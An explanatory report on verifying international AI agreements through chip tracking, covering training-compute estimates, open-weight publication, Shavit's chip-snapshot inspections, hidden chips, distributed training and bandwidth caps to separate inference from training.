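# Verifying AI development through computing power when trained models are published

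## Training, running and publishing a model

Compute-based verification ("compute" means computing power) checks whether companies and governments obey rules on AI development by tracking the specialised chips that do the computing. Researchers have designed several such schemes since 2023, mostly for agreements between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the reasons for starting from chips. Making a leading model requires a great many of them. They are physical, so inspectors can find and count them and governments can withhold them. Few companies are involved in producing them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who has them can copy them.

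The trained model, however, is a file that can be copied as easily as data. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish them online for anyone to download. People can then use and alter a published model without using the chips that trained it.

### What the chips compute

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a small amount of code that combines them with an input text to predict what comes next. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing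 its weights.

The two activities differ in cost, and a simple count gives the difference. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned that to process one token a model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token at inference. Training includes this same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on the weights. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for research on code, gives the reason: each layer of the model needs one calculation for its weights and another for its inputs. Two operations forward and four backward make six,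 and for a training text of D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × (number of tokens processed)

Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because it was small for inputs of 1,024 tokens, but some models now accept a million tokens, and for long inputs the omission can matter. The formulas are good for estimating orders of magnitude, which most rules about training compute depend on.

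They also need care with models that use only part of their weights at a time. A mixture-of-experts model holds many separate blocks of weights and sends each token through a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes behind the research institute's database of AI models, counts only the active blocks. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released both a model and its dimensions. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model in the series has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates 49 billion of them for each token, and went through 33 trillion tokens of pre-training (the long initial run on general text). Its pre-training therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying by all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, about 33 times too much, which could easily make the run appear to exceed a legal threshold that it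 didn't reach.

Running the same model takes about 2 × 49 billion, or roughly 10¹¹, FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a hundred-billionth of the computing used in pre-training. Across all users, inference would use as much computing as pre-training after some 99 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text. A very popular service may well process that many tokens, but no individual user needs to.

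To translate FLOP into chips, analysts count capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, for instance, uses the unit for a projection that runs from 20 million to 400 million. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real training runs reach only 30–50% of the theoretical peak, by Epoch AI's estimate, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. At 40%, the pre-training of DeepSeek's model would occupy 3,000 H100s for about three months. (DeepSeek may have used quite different hardware; the figure is only for scale.)

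An outsider can estimate the total number of operations used to train a model in two ways. One is to calculate it from the model and its data. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilisation rate, which requires no knowledge of the model. Epoch AI prefers the first method where it can use it, because utilisation is usually a guess. A verifier with access to a data centre could try both and ask questions if the results differed.

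Training continues after the long initial run. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller body of text. If it adjusts all the active weights, each token still takes about 6N operations, so fine-tuning needs less computing only because D is smaller. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's model on 100 million tokens would take about 1/330,000 of the computing used to pre-train it. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that the first picks up some of the second's abilities. In the final stages of training V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one.

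Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then learns from their scores, makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute needed for such training, counts the operations one common method uses per parameter and token: 2 to generate the answer, 2 to check it against a frozen copy of the model, and 6 to update the weights. Four of these ten operations are from ordinary forward passes, which use the same arithmetic a chip does when it serves a customer.

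### What publication changes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify and fine-tune. "Published model" means the same thing. Such a model is less open than open-source software, because developers who release weights often withhold the training data or parts of the code. Without these, someone who downloads the model can run and change it but could not rebuild it from scratch.

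A developer publishes a model by uploading the file to a public repository such as Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Each download is a complete working copy that its holder can keep and share even if the developer later takes the page down. The developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues think such terms are often hard to enforce, citing allegations that Meta models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

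When a company instead offers a model through its own servers, users send and receive text but never obtain the weights. The company can keep logs, refuse requests, close accounts, repair faults or withdraw the model. A government that wants to restrict some use of the model can take this up with the company. After publication, the company can do none of this for the copies that other people run, and those people can fine-tune away any safeguards it trained into the weights.

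Theft of the weights has the same effect without the developer's consent. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, one of the first detailed proposals for inspecting chips, Shavit (2023) concedes that once a model exists, people may copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, since inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. A thief may keep the file private, so a stolen model could have one new holder rather than the thousands that a published model has, but the verifier has no list of holders in either case.

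Advanced published models lag the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so publication matters more than it would if developers published only outdated models. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months for V4, based on reasoning benchmarks.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that published models are unusually easy to check across borders, because researchers anywhere can download the weights and test them without trusting the developer. That seems right for questions about the model itself, such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. The download is less useful for finding out how the model was trained or is being used. It reveals the number of parameters, N, but not the amount of text, D, and the training formula needs both.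 It also doesn't show what other models the developer has kept private, or what other people who downloaded the file are doing with it.

### Who has to prove what

The literature on verification borrows the terms "verifier" and "prover" from computer security. The verifier checks compliance, and the prover must show that it has complied. The prover may be a company that answers to its own government, or a government that answers to another government or to an international body. Shavit assumes that the prover would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption reasonably describes a state with much to gain and a reputation to keep.

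Within a country, a regulator can demand records and punish those who falsify them, but no such authority exists between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), explains why a promise between rivals is therefore worth little. A state that holds back while its rival carries on may fall behind, and may be no safer. For example, if a badly secured AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and only one of the two states secures its systems, both still face the danger from the other state's systems. Each side therefore wants evidence about the other before it restrains itself. The START arms control treaties are a precedent. Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles, and in exchange it could be certain that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

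Testing the rival's public products would not be enough. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss systems the rival never offers to the public, and that a dishonest rival might recognise the tester and make the system behave well during the test.

Diplomacy has not reached this stage. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Neither step requires a state to prove anything about its chips or models.

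If states do go further, the rules they might ask a verifier to check fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training | No training run above a set number of FLOP without approval | That no large group of chips carried out such a run |
| Tests before deployment | The developer measures whether a model helps people build weapons before releasing it | That the tests took place, and on the model that the developer then released |
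| Limit on use | Nobody runs the model to carry out cyberattacks | What the people who hold the model do with it |
| Limit on modification | Nobody fine-tunes the safeguards away | That no holder has trained the model further in a forbidden way |

Actual proposals mix these. Shavit imagines a rule that combines a measure of training with a test result, under which a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code must not score above a certain level on a chosen benchmark. Baker and colleagues include halts to further development, public disclosure of training compute and restrictions on military models. They also warn that complying with a technical rule does not guarantee safety. A model may be dangerous even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that its training run stayed under the cap.

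A verifier who tracks chips may not be able to check all four of these kinds of rule once the weights are public, because much of the later activity is too small to observe easily. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Training a leading model is that large, and it happens in few places and takes long enough for an inspector to notice. After publication, many holders can each run the model for an afternoon or fine-tune it over a weekend, using far fewer chips than the original training required.

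Baker and colleagues leave out activity on this scale for two reasons. Checks on it could reach into small clusters and even consumer hardware, and methods that rely on random sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They acknowledge that a leading model may not have to run at large scale to do harm. Shavit also objects on ethical grounds, because exhaustive enforcement at this level would mean surveillance of what private citizens do on their own computers, which he considers highly unacceptable. His scheme therefore covers how the most dangerous models are created and leaves the spread of finished ones to other measures.

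## How chip counts and inspections can detect a large training run

A verifier may be able to detect a large training run by its chips if the run needs thousands of specialised chips, few companies can make them, and few organisations own many of them. The largest runs now meet the first condition. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about 160,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4 would occupy 3,000 on the same basis. Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagree about how long the most capable models will need this much computing power. If they stopped needing it, his scheme would no longer be useful.

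### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes two further bottlenecks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory in each chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. Huawei is the main exception. Its chips, roughly 6% of the total in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. A verifier would therefore need inspectors at Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

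The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips had a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since new chips take time to install. These figures date quickly because the capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of findings. Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

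Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Of the capacity sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between those two governments alone would cover about four-fifths of it.

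The companies that train AI models often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the computing power used by five leading developers, which add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI (xAI before SpaceX bought it) to 1.7 million at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. An inspector who starts from a list of chip owners would find many of the leading training runs in the data centres of Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and would need those companies to say which customer was using a given chip on a given day.

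Outsiders can't yet produce a complete list of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the computing capacity to an unnamed group of other customers, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Sales totals are also uncertain, because chip companies don't consistently disclose exact numbers. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. A verifier with access to factory records should be able to count new chips much more accurately, but would still have to find the old ones.

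### What an inspector could learn from a chip

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it has been computing. A chip training a forbidden model draws the same power and sits in the same kind of building as one training a permitted model. Shavit therefore proposes having the chip keep a record of what it computes.

The weights of a large model don't fit on one chip, so the developer splits them across several. Each chip updates its piece of the model after every batch of training data, and therefore always holds a current version of that piece. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, should pause the chip at random moments, copy the piece into storage that the owner keeps, and record a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches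 it. The owner can keep the weights confidential but can't swap them for other weights later. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

In Shavit's worked examples, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average. In a training run on 3,800 chips, one of them would pause to save a snapshot about every four minutes. The chips work in step, so the others may have to wait during each pause. Shavit suggests setting the snapshot rate as low as detection allows.

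The verifier can learn little from the fragment alone, without knowing the rest of the model or how the developer trained it. The owner must also keep what Shavit calls a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run (including the random seed that fixed the starting weights), the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. One copy of DeepSeek's larger V4 model would fill 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. For every snapshot that an inspector finds, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to it. Training is almost deterministic, and a fragment has millions or billions of weights, so a different training history would be very unlikely to produce the same weights by chance.

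The verifier could check a transcript by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much computing as the original. Shavit adapts a method that needs less computing, called proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. In this check, known as replay, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring saved copies, trains the earlier copy in each pair on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later copy. Tiny hardware differences make even identical runs diverge, so the verifier accepts any result within a small distance of the recorded weights.

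Companies won't want to hand over their data and weights for this. Under Shavit's plan, they first give the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later they load the real files into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection. The replay runs there, so the verifier can learn whether it succeeded but doesn't see the files. The verifier can also use the cluster to test the finished model, for instance to check whether it scores above a set limit on a benchmark.

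Checking transcripts is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers have shown ways to fake a proof-of-learning, and Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, one who knows the true history of the run and may use more computing power on a fake than the run required. He offers partial remedies and leaves a provably secure method to future work. One remedy is for verifiers to keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it looks for undeclared nuclear work. Another is for the owner to commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights the chip will later record. This would work for pre-training on a fixed text but is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

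Shavit also considers an owner who reports one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last left off. He would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short seed. Published models complicate this requirement, because a company that fine-tunes one starts from another developer's trained weights. The verifier could allow the published file as a starting point and check it by its hash. But the resulting model's training compute would then include the original developer's run, which the verifier may never have seen.

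The last part of the scheme is a directory of chip owners. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide in 2023 that could make circuits fine enough for efficient AI chips. Monitors would count each factory's output, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, and follow the parts through packaging, which happens at many more sites. If a batch disappeared, the last company known to have held it would be responsible. The directory would list each finished chip by serial number, and the chip's owner would report any resale or loss. No single country could run a worldwide directory, so Shavit proposes that a consortium of governments do it.

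Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the directory and examine them, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Physical checks are necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security features. Tampering of this kind usually damages the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

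Two groups of chips fall outside these checks. The first is chips used for scientific work such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring. The second is the many older chips that lack the necessary hardware. This gap should shrink with time, since Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years from the release of a leading chip design to the last frontier model trained on it. But older chips still work after leading developers stop using them, and someone with enough of them could train models on them.

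### How many chips to inspect

Random inspection saves labour because a large run leaves evidence on many chips and the verifier needs to find only one. Shavit's formula for the number of inspections is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of Tₘ days, and p is the desired probability of detection. H is the training threshold in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has. f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.

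The quantity q is the probability that inspecting one randomly chosen chip reveals the run. To finish in T days, the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, and dividing by C gives their share of the owner's total. The expression with e is the probability that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during the period. One inspection misses the run with probability 1 − q, so s inspections all miss it with probability (1 − q)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula, apart from the last factor, which spreads the inspections over a run that lasts several periods.

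An owner of 100,000 H100s might spend a full 30-day monitoring period on a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the size of V4's pre-training. An H100 at full speed does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If a chip used in the run saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one during the period. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.6% chance of success, and about 62 inspections are needed for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, which comes to 758 a year. Shavit's table has 771, apparently because he used an approximation that is accurate only when the chance of success per inspection is very small. Either way, an inspector would examine less than 1% of the owner's chips in a year.

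Shavit's calculation assumes that chips run at full speed, which never happens in real runs. At 40% utilisation, the owner would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 300 inspections a year would be enough. However, a snapshot is incriminating only if it comes from after the run passed the threshold H, because the owner might have stopped before then. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier must set H at half that amount, which doubles the number of inspections needed at full speed to about 1,530 a year.

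An owner might try to escape detection by running fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then visit more times before the run ends. Shavit calculates that this raises the chance of escape by less than 5%. Cooperation between owners is a more serious problem. If a government made ten companies each contribute a few chips, the run would take up only a small share of any one company's stock. Inspectors can counter this by treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's chips, but that requires many more inspections. The table shows how many inspections per year the formula gives for a 90% chance of detection, with the same 30 days and snapshot rate.

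| Training threshold H | Owner with 100,000 H100s | 10 million H100s worldwide | 20 million H100s worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7,600 | 764,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 750 | 76,000 | 153,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 7,600 | 15,000 |

Lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many inspections, and so does having ten times as many chips. Faster chips also require more inspections, because an evader needs fewer chips. Shavit guesses that an inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. For a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he calculates that a threshold of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock at the end of 2025 would require about 150 inspectors for the same threshold, and about 1,500 for a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

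These numbers are manageable for an international agency, but they hold only if a snapshot from a forbidden run always exposes it. This requires secure firmware and transcripts that nobody can fake, and inspectors cannot yet count on either.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to verify compliance that don't all depend on the same technology. They distinguish between computing that the owner has declared and undeclared computing. The verifier must establish that the declared work produced the models and outputs in the declaration, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared work, the verifier must account for everything the known data centres did and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

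A company could pass every check on its declared work and still break the rules. It might describe one training run truthfully while carrying out another on chips it reports as idle, and replaying the declared run would not reveal the hidden one.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all these questions on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
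|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but a supplier might tamper with them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
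| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and the declared work must add up to it | Engineers could add them to existing data centres; estimating computation from power use is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to implement; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and with precedents; some staff may lie convincingly |
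| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use for arms control; other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

The analog sensors help check whether supposedly idle chips were in use. If a data centre's electricity use implies 10²⁵ FLOP in a month but the declared jobs total 6 × 10²⁴, the owner has to explain the difference. However, a badly written program can use as much power as a good one for less useful computation, so a dishonest owner could claim that the declared jobs ran inefficiently. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an open problem how to estimate the best utilisation that a given job could have reached on given hardware.

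Only the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The layers may also be less independent than they appear. For example, network taps and analog sensors both need trusted clusters for the analysis, so a flaw in those clusters could affect both.

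Even the complete system would not cover runs much smaller than V4's pre-training, because Baker and colleagues limit it to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. These smaller runs could go undetected even if no one tried to hide them.

### Chips that nobody has found

Shavit's sampling and Baker and colleagues' accounting both start from a list of chips, so they cannot cover chips missing from it. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how many chips might be missing. The estimate is part of Plan A, a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Under it, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit.

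According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the group expects such a search to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide easily, and investigators could trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. The post estimates that the monitoring equipment for the licensed sites is one to two years away, which seems optimistic given the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list.

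The missing 1.5% is a large amount of computing. One H100 at 40% utilisation does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The results below use this figure and a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, except for the China row, which uses 2 million because China has a tenth of the world's capacity.

| Unmonitored compute | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world stock | 300,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
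| 0.1% of the world stock | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.5% of China's stock | 30,000 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A single evader with 1.5% of the world's chips could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about seven weeks. Even if the search found 99.9% of chips, the remaining 0.1% could carry out V4's pre-training six times. One party is unlikely to control every missing chip in the world, so the figure for China is probably the better guide to what a single state could do. The totals could also be up to twice as high if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

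According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The AI Futures Project doesn't claim that the hidden chips would be harmless. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went into experiments, not final training runs. This gives some support for expecting slow progress, because a secret project that wanted to overtake the rest of the world would have to run many such experiments. Repeating a known run would take much less computing power. Published models weaken the argument, however, because a secret project could start from the best available model and use its chips to improve it.

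Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 98.5%. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China and more than 3% of the world's stock. Sales records are little help in finding these chips because the recorded buyer doesn't have them. If the Chinese government joined the search, it could find many of them in ordinary data centres, but the United States would have to trust that it had reported them all.

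Hiding a large number of chips in one place would be difficult. The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s and draws 1.1 gigawatts. At the same rate, 300,000 H100-equivalents at one site would need nearly half a gigawatt. Electricity companies would notice a site of that size, and it would be visible in satellite images. A site with 30,000 would need about 47 megawatts and be less conspicuous. An evader could attract even less attention by spreading the chips over many small sites.

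### Small clusters and distributed training

An agreement has to set the size above which a group of chips must be declared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, set this limit very low in the treaty it proposed in 2025. The owner of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to register it with a coalition of states, which would then monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost more than half a million dollars at the 2022 price of $34,000 each, so hardly anyone would exceed the limit by accident. In 90 days, 16 H100s could do about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 0.5% of the computation used to pre-train V4.

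Without a rule on connections, an owner could divide a large cluster on paper into many small ones. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a job together, or if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that its researchers picked this speed because almost no internet connection outside a data centre reaches it, while the links between AI chips are much faster. According to Shavit, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, nearly 300 times the threshold.

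Training usually needs such fast links because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly. In distributed training, a developer tries to use slow links instead. Each small site, or node, calculates how the weights should change based on a different portion of the data, and the nodes then share these changes over the internet. MIRI's draft already forbade this, since the nodes would be working on a job together, but the ban was hard to enforce. Each node would be below the registration limit, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

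MIRI reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work at larger scales. In April 2026 it added a memory limit to its definition of a cluster, so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have far more memory for their speed than an H100 does, so a node could previously contain many of them without reaching the limit on computing capacity. MIRI calculates that secretly training a frontier model under the new rule would cost nearly twice as much and take five times as many nodes. These figures are quite uncertain because the simulator extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried.

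MIRI expects a secret network of this kind to need tens of thousands of nodes, and a rough calculation supports that order of magnitude. Matching Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 10,000 nodes of 16 H100s each, even if slow connections between nodes didn't slow the training. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any of them might report it. The treaty would protect and reward those who did. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites, and evidence at one node might lead them to the rest, although an evader could disguise the traffic between nodes.

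Nobody has come close to training a frontier model by decentralised training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, which no government could organise secretly. Secret training will become easier as chips and algorithms improve. Plan A's supporters accept that once a laboratory can train a dangerous model on the hardware of a typical university department, states that don't trust each other will be unable to verify an agreement.

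The memory limit also affects people who only want to run a published model. The 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's larger V4 model take up 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits each, too much for an unregistered cluster to hold in accelerator memory. At 4 bits each they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits with memory left over.

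## Telling inference from training in a monitored data centre

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors check individual chips for evidence of a forbidden training run. Several newer proposals, including Plan A, would let a monitored data centre keep running existing models (inference) but try to make new training there impossible or too slow to be useful. This is largely because the chips that train models also serve customers, and companies would lose income if an agreement required them to be switched off. A verifier who can tell inference from training could stop training without stopping inference.

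In inference-only verification, the verifier must establish that the declared work is inference on an existing model and that it accounts for nearly everything the machines did. But the owner wants the verifier to learn as little as possible about its weights, code and customers' conversations.

Monitoring doesn't have to separate inference from training perfectly, because some chips will escape it anyway. If 0.1% of the world's chips stay hidden, slowing training on all the others by a factor of 1,000 reduces their combined contribution to about that of the hidden ones. If 1.5% stay hidden, a factor of about 65 is enough. Slowing the monitored chips further would gain little.

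### Limits on data flow between racks

In large training runs, the many copies of the model keep exchanging updates, which contain one number for every weight. In inference, each copy answers its own requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Training it would move about 10¹¹ bytes a second in and out of each group of chips. A group of 72 chips, about as many of Nvidia's leading chips as one rack now holds, needs about 10⁶ bytes a second to serve customers.

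The verifier can therefore cap the rate at which each rack sends and receives data. The verifier only needs to measure the volume of traffic, so the owner can encrypt the contents. Suppose the cap is 10 MB/s and the developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, an update is one terabyte, and sending it takes 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Without the cap, a whole training step might take ten seconds. With the cap, a run of only a thousand updates would take more than three years.

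Researchers disagree about how low the cap can go. A forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests 100 KB/s per rack. It starts from Google's reported traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month, spread over about 3 million H100-equivalents with 100 in each rack. The post gives the result as 12 billion tokens per rack per second, which must be a slip, since the division comes to about 6,000. As the post goes on to say, 6,000 tokens take up roughly 20 KB. This is an average, however, and a cap of 100 KB/s would probably slow a busy rack, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for 72 chips at full speed. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design brief, allows far more than 100 KB/s, to leave room for images and other bulky inputs.

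| Proposed cap | Source | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s per rack | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 116 days |
| 1 MB/s per server | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 12 days |
| 125 MB/s per rack | Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype with two servers, each holding two older Nvidia chips. Training sent 2–3 GB/s between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 KB/s. Among the inference tasks, image generation came closest to the cap, peaking at 700 KB/s. They also tried DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150–200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

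The monitor in this prototype is software on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. A real version would need hardware that the verifier can trust. An evader could also send the same data slowly enough to stay under the cap. In the trillion-weight example, 500 steps take about 83 minutes and sending the update takes 28 hours, so training slows by a factor of about 20. The forum post cites research in which developers compressed such updates a hundredfold with little loss, which would remove most of the remaining delay. Nobody has shown that these methods work together across the thousands of racks in a leading run. If they do work together, a cap of 10 MB/s would not slow training a thousandfold.

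A cap also has no effect on training that stays inside one rack. By Lucid Computing's figures, a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 40% utilisation performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations a second. One such rack could pre-train DeepSeek's V4 in about 13 months without exchanging any updates, if the training state fitted in its memory. Lucid Computing would restrict each rack's memory to what inference requires, and send customers' requests to racks at random so that racks can't easily pass work to each other. It estimates that this would make training a model ten times larger than today's largest at least 350 times as expensive. An AI system generated the appendix that contains this estimate, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. Lucid Computing accepts that the guarantee is weaker for models smaller than today's largest, which include most published models.

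Reinforcement learning is even harder to stop with a cap, because so much of it is inference. The monitored racks could generate the practice answers while hidden chips elsewhere calculated the updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. The owner would have to keep bringing new weights into the monitored racks, which memory wipes would obstruct, and getting the answers out, which replay would obstruct.

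### Memory wipes

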